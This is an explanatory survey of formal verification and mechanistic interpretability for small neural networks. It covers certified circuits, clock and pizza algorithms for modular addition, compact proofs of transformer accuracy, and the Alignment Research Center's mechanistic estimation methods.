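Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, used a verifier to find contracts inside trained networks. Each contract's precondition is a pattern of active and inactive neurons at one layer, and its guarantee is a property of the output, such as a particular class. The researchers recorded which neurons were active on many inputs, trained a decision tree to predict the output property from these on-off values, and read candidate patterns from its branches. They then used a solver to try to prove that each pattern guarantees the property for every input that produces it.

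In the small network above, suppose every recorded input with n₁ active belongs to class A. Then "n₁ active" is a candidate precondition for A. A solver would reject it with a counterexample such as x = 1 and y = 0.9, where A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.9. If the precondition also requires n₂ to be inactive, B scores 0 and A scores at least 3n₁, which is positive, so the contract holds for any value of n₃. The precondition then covers all inputs with x > y and x + y ≤ 1, a quarter of the input square.

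Fixing neurons also makes the proof easier. The three neurons have up to eight on-off combinations, but only two remain once the pattern fixes n₁ and n₂. Gopinath and colleagues used patterns to divide proofs about ACAS Xu, a family of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, with the pattern as a boundary inside the network. One half of the proof shows that a set of inputs always produces the pattern, and the other shows that the pattern always produces the desired output.

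These are real contracts, and they pass the fourth test for a module. But each contract concerns a state of a whole layer, may cover few realistic inputs, and need not explain what any neuron computes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) discusses later work in which Geng and colleagues used activation patterns as specifications for regions larger than small neighbourhoods of single images, then tried to remove unnecessary neurons from the patterns.

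Researchers have also used such activation patterns to check systems that contain a network. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studied an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a network's position estimates from camera images. The researchers replaced the camera and network with a table of error probabilities measured on test images, then calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway. During operation, the system could reject estimates made when the network's activity did not match a pattern associated with correct answers. The resulting guarantee is statistical because it depends on the measured probabilities.

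A related 2023 paper, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, computes the weakest assumption on the network's outputs that keeps the aircraft safe. Engineers can monitor whether the outputs satisfy this assumption during operation. The assumption serves as a contract for the whole network and doesn't require any modules inside it.

### Circuits with certificates

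Hadad and colleagues used verifiers to certify circuits. Their circuits consist of neurons or, in convolutional networks, filters. They certify three properties.

The first is agreement over a continuous region of inputs. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, the circuit's output must stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in a small neighbourhood around each chosen image. The check places a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feeds both the same input, and uses a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

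The second is robustness to patching, which requires the circuit to stay within the tolerance when the rest of the network takes any activity that some input in a given region could produce. This addresses the objection that zero is an arbitrary replacement value.

The third is minimality, which is harder to define than it looks. Take a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x from three components. Removing any one of them changes the output, so the full set looks minimal. But removing both ReLUs leaves x, which is correct. Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish four levels:

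- Quasi-minimal: removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit.
- Locally minimal: removing any single component breaks it.
- Subset-minimal: removing any group of components breaks it.
- Cardinally minimal: no valid circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

Their basic algorithm starts with the full network and tries to remove each component in turn, keeping a removal only if the verifier certifies the result. They prove that it finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. The example above violates this condition, since adding one ReLU to x gives the wrong answer. The condition holds when they certify both input and patching robustness, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of activities from different inputs is reachable. The last requirement is strong, because mixing two inputs can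 make ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both active, which no single input can do.

To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for small sets of components whose removal breaks the network. Under the same condition, every valid circuit must include at least one component from each set, which gives a lower bound on a circuit's size. Some circuits found by the basic algorithm reached this bound, so they are as small as possible.

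The table compares certified circuits with ordinary ones, which the same removal algorithm produced by checking only the chosen images. It gives the results for the first property, including average circuit sizes and times.

| Dataset | Components in network | Ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that are robust | Certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
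| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

Hadad and colleagues report 31 neurons in the MNIST network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34. All the certified circuits are robust by construction, while for patching, between 33% and 63% of ordinary circuits were robust, depending on the dataset and on whether zeros or averages replaced the missing activity. Certified circuits were about the same size as ordinary ones, with about one to three more components on average. On CIFAR-10, however, they kept 66 of the 72 filters, so they barely isolated a part of the network.

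The size of the improvement depends on what counts as agreement. The MNIST figure is based on a maximum difference of 2 in the correct class's score. When the correct class only had to keep half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of ordinary circuits passed, up from 19%.

The guarantees are also local. Each circuit's guarantee covers only three images from one class (or three runway images) and tiny changes to them, and another three images may need a different circuit. Allowing larger changes strengthened the guarantee, but the circuits grew to include most of the network, which makes them less modular. On MNIST, when Hadad and colleagues raised the allowed change per pixel from the main experiment's 0.01 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew from 15.8 neurons to 28.8. On TaxiNet, doubling the allowed change from 0.005 to 0.01 raised the average to 7.9 of the 8 filters.

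Scale is the other limit. Removing components one at a time takes at least one verification query per component, and each query covers both the full network and the circuit. Hadad and colleagues capped the main search in each query at 45 seconds, and 1% to 5% of the robustness checks on ordinary circuits ended without an answer. Certifying patching robustness took an average of 90 minutes per circuit on a CIFAR-10 network with 72 filters. A single layer of a large language model can have tens of thousands of neurons, and attention multiplies activities together, which makes tight bounds harder to compute. Hadad and colleagues say current verifiers are limited on state-of-the-art models, but they expect their method to reach larger networks as verifiers improve. Other researchers have tried to shorten such proofs by using a human explanation of how the network works.

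## A transformer that adds numbers modulo a prime

Addition modulo a prime has a known formula, and since 2023 researchers have used it to work out what a small transformer computes at almost every step. Nobody has such a formula for recognising a shirt, so researchers could extract and certify parts of image classifiers without knowing how those parts work.

Adding two numbers a and b modulo p means keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by p, so 100 + 50 modulo 113 is 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on this task, with p = 113. The network takes a, b and an equals sign as input, scores every possible answer c, and picks the one with the highest score.

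The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Grokking didn't happen without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or some other form of regularisation.

### Adding angles on a clock

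On a clock face, 10 + 3 = 1. Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees and three o'clock at 90. Together they make 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, or one o'clock. Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network adds in this way on several circles at once. Each circle has a frequency k, a whole number that determines how far apart consecutive numbers sit. With w = 2πk/p, the steps are:

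1. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, places a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b at (cos wb, sin wb).
2. The attention and MLP blocks combine the points into one whose angle is the sum:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. The output weights give each candidate c the score
   cos(w(a+b)) cos wc + sin(w(a+b)) sin wc = cos(w(a+b−c)).

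The score is 1 when c is the right answer, because w(a+b−c) is then a whole number of turns. Every other c scores lower, because p is prime, so no two numbers share a point on the circle.

With one circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. For p = 59 and k = 1, it scores 1 and they score cos(2π/59), or 0.994. The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies, whose waves all peak at the right answer but are mostly out of phase elsewhere. With k = 3, 17 and 44, weighted equally, the right answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores 1.94.

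Nanda and colleagues' main network relies on five frequencies. Ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, approximate the map from its neurons to the scores with an error below 0.55%. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in activity, and replacing those neurons with their formulas did not change accuracy. Keeping only the ten corresponding directions in the MLP's activity halved the loss (the error that training minimises). Removing those directions instead raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, worse than guessing at random.

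### Reading the sum from a midpoint

The second step needs products such as cos wa cos wb. Attention can compute them because a head multiplies what it copies by a weight that depends on the tokens. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed this option by giving every token the same fixed attention weight. The MLP then receives only the average of the two points, but the network still learned to add modulo 59 perfectly. They called this network's method the "pizza" algorithm and the earlier one the "clock".

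The midpoint of the two points is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The second bracket gives a direction, at half the angle of the sum, and the factor in front sets the midpoint's distance from the centre. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network only needs to identify that line, or the pizza slice around it.

To recover the full angle, the network has to double the half angle. Absolute values are enough for this, and two ReLUs can compute one, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t. With t = w(a+b)/2, applying this to the midpoint gives approximately |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b)). The same operation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The third step of the clock then produces the pizza score:

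|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between a and b. When p = 59, k = 1 and a − b = 29, the two points are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is almost at the centre. The factor is then cos(29π/59), or about 0.027, so the wave is almost forty times weaker than when a = b.

Other frequencies compensate because the same two numbers are not opposite on every circle. The three main circles in Zhong and colleagues' network have k = 3, 17 and 44, and for a − b = 29 their factors are 0.080, 0.437 and 0.389. If the circles count equally, the right answer still scores highest, at 0.91 compared with 0.70 for the best wrong answer. This lead is about a fifth of the lead when a = b.

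Zhong and colleagues tested this by cutting the embedding down to selected circles. With one circle, accuracy was 32.8% overall and fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. Accuracy was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in scores from a single circle, while the clock formula explained 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, by contrast, accuracy did not depend on a − b, and three circles were enough for 100%.

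### The MLP as numerical integration

These accounts describe what enters and leaves the MLP, but not how its hundreds of neurons turn one into the other. The formula with |cos t| and |sin t| shows that doubling is possible, but the real neurons follow a more complicated pattern. Earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every pair of inputs. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that a list of every input and output is no simpler than the MLP itself, and that such a list is infeasible for larger input spaces.

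Yip and colleagues trained networks with fixed attention and p = 59, then grouped the neurons by their main frequency. Ignoring the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, neuron i in a group computes ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φᵢ)) and adds a multiple of cos(wc + ψᵢ) to the score of each c, where the input phase φᵢ and the output phase ψᵢ come from the neuron's weights. In the group with frequency k = 12, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase, with an R² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). The input phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle.

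A sum over many evenly spread neurons approximates an integral, just as many narrow rectangles approximate the area under a curve. Writing t for w(a+b)/2, the integral from −π to π is

∫ ReLU(cos(t+φ)) cos(wc+2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c)).

Substituting θ = t + φ shows why. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − w(a+b−c)), which expands to cos 2θ cos(w(a+b−c)) + sin 2θ sin(w(a+b−c)). The sine term integrates to zero by symmetry, leaving cos(w(a+b−c)) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which is 2/3. Each neuron acts as one rectangle in the sum that approximates the integral, and the doubled output phase turns the half angle into the full one.

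More neurons give a better approximation, just as more rectangles do. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, built networks for p = 97 directly from similar formulas, with random phases and no training. Accuracy was 37% with 64 neurons, 98% with 256 and 99.99% with 512. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) includes a proof that the probability of a correct answer from such a network tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

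The integral also lets researchers bound the MLP's error without trying every input. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so at a distance x from a neuron's phase, the curve differs from that neuron's rectangle by at most 2x. Adding up these differences over the rectangles gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c. Yip and colleagues add a second term for the small mismatch between the output phase and twice the input phase. The calculation processes each neuron once, rather than once for each of the 3,481 input pairs. The table gives the results as fractions of the integral's average size.

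| Frequency k | Actual error, from trying every input | Bound, from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Any bound below 1 is somewhat informative, but these are roughly 11 to 16 times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues explain that they can't yet efficiently account for the way errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel. The bound also doesn't prove that the network adds correctly, because it covers only the doubling step and an error half the size of the typical signal could change which answer scores highest. Running the network on all 3,481 pairs would prove that at once. The shorter calculation is interesting because the length of a proof can be used to measure understanding.

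The pattern is common but not universal. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starts. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. Among those 100 networks, 78 had phases that were close to doubled at every key frequency, and 54 had roughly evenly spread phases.

Unexpectedly, the clock formula matched the final scores of this supposed pizza network better than the pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weak response that most neurons have at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)). In the example with k = 1 and a − b = 29, cos(w(a−b)) is −0.999, so the extra term supports the right answer at almost full strength where the main term has shrunk to 0.027. Zhong and colleagues had found the same correction as extra circles in the embedding.

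He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, confirmed the doubled phases in a simpler network without attention. They also replaced the network's ReLU activation function after training. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 parts cancel across neurons when the phases are evenly spread, so only the even part, which is the same for x and −x, should matter. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² or x⁴. It fell to about 4%, chance level for p = 23, with x or x³, which have no even part.

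### Two algorithms or one

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed fixed and ordinary attention. By their measures, networks with mostly fixed attention learned the pizza algorithm, and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm. The transition was fairly sharp, and its position depended on the network's width. Some networks near the transition may use both algorithms. For a simplified version of training, He and colleagues proved that the random starting weights also matter, because each neuron settles on the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned.

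Many networks used neither algorithm. Among one-layer networks with perfect validation accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers on circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of these arrangements for later.

Networks that all add perfectly give the same answers, but they may fail differently when disturbed. In a pizza network, the correct answer's score is least ahead of the next-highest score when the two inputs are nearly opposite on the network's main circles, so rounding the weights would probably cause errors on those pairs first. An engineer who has verified an explanation in one network therefore can't assume that it holds in another, even if both learned from the same data.

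More recent work suggests that the clock and the pizza differ less than Zhong and colleagues thought. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including one with fixed attention and one with ordinary attention. In both of these designs, the inputs to groups of neurons that share a frequency mostly formed the filled disc that midpoints produce. The same was true of a "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

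The two designs still differ, however. With ordinary attention, a few neurons receive angles that are already partly combined, and Zhong and colleagues' measures separate the designs on average, though not in every case. The evidence fits a difference of degree, in which attention does a little of the multiplication and the MLP does most of it.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm related to the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders after division by 7 and 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. If the first two remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the third must be 10. Each of the first two narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number below 91 is in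 both sets.

A prime has no smaller factors to use in this way, but circles can be used similarly. For p = 59 and frequency k = 17, adding 7 to a number moves it one place around the circle, because 17 × 7 is 1 modulo 59. So 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14 are neighbours. A neuron with this frequency is active on a run of such neighbours, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Neurons with other frequencies are active on different runs, and the right answer is the number that is in all of them.

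They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 59, their formula implies that four random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer's score exceeds every other answer's by more than a tenth of the maximum score. A modulus a hundred times larger would need eight frequencies. They also replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, and accuracy stayed at 100% under a wide range of training settings.

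This is good evidence for a shared strategy, but the abstract description leaves out details an engineer would need. It applies equally to the clock and the pizza, so it can't predict which pairs have the smallest leads. McCracken and colleagues also say that their theorem doesn't determine how many neurons each frequency needs.

### The frequency groups as modules

The best candidates for modules here are the groups of neurons that share a frequency, because their interface is narrow. In Nanda and colleagues' network, for example, 44 neurons respond mainly to the frequency k = 14, and their effect on the scores consists almost entirely of one sine and one cosine at that frequency.

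The experiments with the ten directions show that the five frequencies together are sufficient and necessary. Removing any one of them also raised the loss significantly. The third test, specificity, barely applies because the network has only one task and every group contributes to it.

The result on the fourth test, whether a description is correct on all inputs, is mixed. Anyone can check the whole network's answers on every pair of inputs, which isn't possible for most networks. But the descriptions of its parts are approximations, and the only bound on their error that doesn't require trying every input, from Yip and colleagues, is loose. On the fifth test, the swapped activation functions and isolated circles show that some changed arrangements behave as predicted. None of these experiments moved a group of neurons into another network.

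An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network itself computes, including its errors. Keeping only the ten directions made Nanda and colleagues' network perform better, so those directions are not a fully faithful description of it. Swaroop reports an extreme case in networks trained with 30% of their labels corrupted, which got 0.40% of new pairs right. Replacing their weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases raised accuracy to 95.8%. A control with random weights indicated that the procedure did not supply the algorithm by itself. The networks therefore contained most of the algorithm, but the idealised version would mispredict their answers on nearly every new pair.

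Good accuracy can also hide smaller mismatches. In Swaroop's networks with clean labels, the input weights looked more like square waves than cosines. But idealised networks with either shape scored above 99.9%, so accuracy could not show which shape was right.

### Beyond modular addition

Researchers knew what to look for in these networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a few shared waves can represent the whole p × p addition table. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes this use of Fourier transforms, which break a function into waves, as specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) predicts that exact analysis will be difficult even for other modular operations, because some have no known formula to compare the network with. Most of what a language model does has no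 known formula either.

The small input space also helped, since researchers could check each proposed step on every pair of inputs. Nanda and colleagues add that analyzing a network with a single circuit took a lot of manual work, and that larger models have more and bigger circuits.

The circuit can also appear when a model is trained on a larger, more complicated arithmetic task. In one such model, *Assign and Add* (2026) found an MLP neuron whose inputs matched the expected wave at k = 11 almost perfectly. But the task still includes modular addition, so the researchers could use the same known formula to recognise the circuit.

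## A proof of accuracy built from the parts of a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, an even simpler task than modular addition. They used an explanation of the transformer's parts to prove a mathematical guarantee about the whole network.

The researchers trained 151 transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention head, no MLP and a residual stream of 32 dimensions. There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and the average network gets 99.92% of them right. The researchers measured this by running every input, so they could compare each proof with the network's true accuracy. The proofs cover the whole input space, whereas the guarantees for Hadad and colleagues' certified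 circuits covered tiny regions around a few images.

### The three paths

The network gives its answer at the position of the last number. The score for each possible answer depends on which numbers the head attends to, what it copies from them, and what a direct path from the last number adds to the score.

For the first path, Gross and colleagues multiplied out the weights to get a 64 × 64 table of attention scores, one for every pairing of a last number with a number that the head might attend to. A singular value decomposition splits such a table into a sum of simple patterns, each with a singular value that measures its size. The leading pattern had a singular value of about 7,800, and the next about 13. In the leading pattern, the last number makes almost no difference, and the score rises steadily with the number attended to. The path can therefore be described very briefly as giving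 more attention to larger numbers. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets, relative to the others, by about 3.4.

A second table shows how attending to each number changes the score of each answer. Attending to a number mostly raises that number's own score, to about 22 points above the average for other answers. This fails for some numbers below about 7, but that should matter only when all four numbers in the input are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of inputs.

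The direct path's contributions average only about 2.5 points in size. The order of the numbers matters even less. When the researchers removed the order's effect on attention, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

These descriptions are accurate on most inputs, but on some the largest number leads by only a small margin. With the input 40, 40, 41, 40 and the average figures above, the head puts 53% of its attention on 41 and 47% on the three 40s together, so 41 leads by only about 1.5 points. The direct path is large enough to reverse that lead, so a proof has to account for it.

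### Proof as worst-case ablation

Each proof consists of a program and an argument. The program uses a network's weights to compute a lower bound on its accuracy, and the argument shows that this bound holds for any network of this design. The proof for a particular network is the argument plus a record of the program's run, so the number of operations in the run measures the proof's length. The explanation of the network only guides the researchers in writing the program. If the explanation is wrong, the bound will be too low to be useful, but still valid.

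In effect, the program ablates whatever the researchers can't explain, replacing it with the values that would do the most damage instead of zeros or averages. Suppose the explained parts give the right answer a lead of 10 points, and the unexplained parts can change that lead by at most 4. The right answer then wins by at least 6. If the unexplained parts could change the lead by 12, the program would have to count the input as wrong, even if the network gets it right.

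The simplest program runs the network on every input. It needs no explanation, but takes about 2^47 operations, or 140 trillion.

The "cubic" proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of distracting numbers can't disrupt the output more than the worst of them repeated. For the input 3, 17, 50, 20, the program keeps the largest number, 50, and the last number, 20. It checks inputs that fill the other positions with 3s or 50s, then with 17s or 50s. If the network is right on all of these, it is right on the original. The program therefore only has to check combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other, of which there are fewer than 64³, or 262,144. It also assumes the worst possible order, which weakens the accuracy bound only slightly because order has little effect on the output.

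The "sub-cubic" proofs use more of the explanation to avoid going through even these combinations. Numbers far below the largest get little attention, so the program groups them and applies a worst-case bound to the whole group. It also finds the worst case for different paths separately, which takes less computation but can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose one path contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 100. The true total is always 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives −100. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average effect of y from one term into the other before they take the minimums, which recovers the exact answer in this example.

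They devised 102 proof strategies in total. The table shows some of them, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 2^30 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 2^14 | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 2^13 | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging refinement | 2^21 | 2^13 | 0.349 |
| Attention table simplified to its leading patterns | 2^22 | 2^12 | 0.675 |
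| Attention table simplified, with cheaper error bounds | 2^21 | 2^12 | 0.316 |
| Direct path simplified, with a crude error bound | 2^21 | 2^13 | 0.000003 |

The unexplained dimensions are the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the proof's assumptions about its structure. Running the network on every input requires no such assumptions, so it leaves 64 scores for each of the 64^4 inputs, a total of 2^30 unexplained dimensions. The last proof in the table guarantees the right answer on only about 57 inputs.

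The cubic proof clearly offers the best trade-off here. It needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. The last three proofs need operations that grow more slowly in number as some of the matrices get larger, but at this size they need no fewer than the plain sub-cubic proof.

Proofs that use more of the explanation generally guarantee a lower accuracy, because a more compressed description of the network leaves out more. But within one type of proof, a more accurate explanation allows a higher guarantee. Networks whose attention tables were closer to a single pattern tended to have higher guaranteed accuracy.

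The approach is more useful when there are too many inputs to test. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. With the same vocabulary of 64, the cubic proof guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, in under two minutes. Running every input of length 20 would take about 2^148 operations. The program counts groups of inputs that it has shown the network answers correctly, so it also identifies which inputs the guarantee covers. On those inputs the network has a contract in the full sense, and the precondition is that the input belongs to the covered set. However, the contract is for the whole network, and the proof establishes it by bounding how much each path can contribute.

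### How small errors ruin the shorter proofs

The attention table is the product of four matrices. Multiplying them out is one of the larger computations that the shorter proofs are designed to avoid. Gross and colleagues instead separated the leading patterns from each matrix, which left a remainder that is itself a product of four matrices that look like random noise.

The remainder's true effect is small. It changes the difference between two attention scores by at most about 2, while increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7 on the same scale. But it is hard to prove that the effect is small without doing the full multiplication.

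| Method for bounding the remainder | Bound on the change | Equivalent change in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out and inspect every entry | 2.0 (exact) | 0.3 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 11.8 | 1.7 |
| Product of the four largest singular values | 46.8 | 6.7 |
| Product of the four matrices' overall sizes | 2,670 | 382 |

The last method uses the least compute. It can't rule out that the head attends more to 0 than to 63, since those numbers are only 63 steps apart. Gross and colleagues found a better method that lowered the bound to 5.7 in their main network, but a version of it that used less compute gave a bound of 97.

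The bounds are large because the researchers treat each matrix separately, so they have to allow for the largest error in one matrix feeding directly into the largest error in the next. In the trained network, the errors mostly point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. The general error bound for chained descriptions grows in the same way. Here, that growth makes a remainder that hardly affects the network look over a thousand times larger than it is.

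Gross and colleagues suspect that networks often have no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't accumulate. If they are right, better descriptions of the parts won't be enough, because they don't explain how the errors combine.

### Proofs for networks that combine permutations

Other researchers have since used compact proofs to choose between explanations. Yip and colleagues' error bound for the MLP in modular addition belongs to the same line of work. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine permutations. Each network takes two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and outputs the result of doing one after the other.

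Earlier researchers had proposed two explanations for such networks. One was based on representing permutations as matrices, and the other on cosets, which are sets of related permutations on which a neuron's input weights are roughly constant. Wu and colleagues found that the weights of many neurons come from a small set of vectors that each permutation only rearranges, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Neither earlier explanation included this structure.

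This structure makes a short proof possible. If x and y are the inputs and z is a candidate answer, an idealised version of the network gives z a score that depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ means undoing x. For the right answer, this combination is always the permutation that changes nothing. The right answer therefore has the same lead over the other answers for every pair of inputs, and running the idealised network once is enough to measure that lead. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. The real network must be right for every pair of inputs where the lead is larger than the possible discrepancy.

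Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. For about half of the networks it guaranteed nothing. The researchers inspected those networks and found that many did not fit the explanation, for example because they lacked neurons that it requires. A proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network.

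Ordinary interventions were much less informative. Wu and colleagues took an earlier set of interventions, whose results had seemed to fit the coset explanation, and repeated them on a network where that explanation could not be true. The results again seemed to fit. This is a good reason to prefer proofs where they are available, since an explanation has to be nearly complete to give a tight bound. A failed proof is weaker evidence, because the researchers may have turned a good explanation into a loose bound.

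In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared compact proofs with clustering, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders (networks that learn features from activity). They judged the proofs promising because the proofs take account of many of the qualities that make an explanation good. Jaburi had also worked on the permutation proofs.

### Typical-case estimates

One response to the noise problem is to give up certainty and estimate what the unexplained parts will probably do. Gross and colleagues' figures show how much this can help. The overall size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying the sizes of the four noise matrices gives about 1,888, and the worst-case bound of 2,670 comes from that number. If the matrices are unrelated, however, each of the three matrix multiplications should shrink the result by a factor of about √32,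 because neighbouring matrices share 32 dimensions. The expected size of the matrix product is then 1,888/(√32)³, or about 10.4, and its actual size is 13.1.

That estimate is very good for almost no work, but it is too low to serve as a bound in a proof.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, describes its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. It now works mainly on estimates of this kind. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run the network on N random inputs and take the mean. According to the conjecture, every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, that allows an algorithm to estimate that average at least as accurately in the same time by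 reasoning from the weights.

The potential advantage is largest for rare events. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10^−18, so sampling alone would take about 10^18 runs to see it happen once. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the three estimates.

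ARC calls such estimates "mechanistic" but has no formal definition of the term. The main idea is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC also doesn't expect people to understand the explanations, which may be as large and incomprehensible as the network. This differs greatly from the search for modules, because an algorithm could use such an explanation to predict a network's behaviour even if the network had no parts that an engineer would recognise.

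The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights when its inputs follow a normal distribution. The method carries a description of the distribution of activity from layer to layer. The description starts with averages and covariances (which measure how pairs of neurons vary together) and can add higher-order corrections. For example, if a neuron's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after a ReLU can be calculated without running the network, and is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

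Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, its method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. It did even better on rare outputs, sometimes estimating probabilities to within 30% when they were a hundred times too small for sampling to detect reliably with a similar amount of computation. It often took longer to run than sampling, though, because the researchers had not optimised the code for their hardware.

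The most important limitation is that the networks in these experiments were untrained. Training creates the kind of structure that the method ignores, and ARC has not yet extended the method to trained networks in general. Earlier work is somewhat encouraging, since *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, reports that methods using a model's internals estimate the probability of rare outputs better than naive sampling does.

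Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Its creators do not think the field is close to fully understanding even these. Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026) describes one of the tasks, finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, which sounds barely harder than Gross and colleagues' task. Hilton proposes a more modest goal than full understanding, which is to estimate a network's error without samples at least as accurately as sampling would for the same computing budget, but even that can be surprisingly hard.

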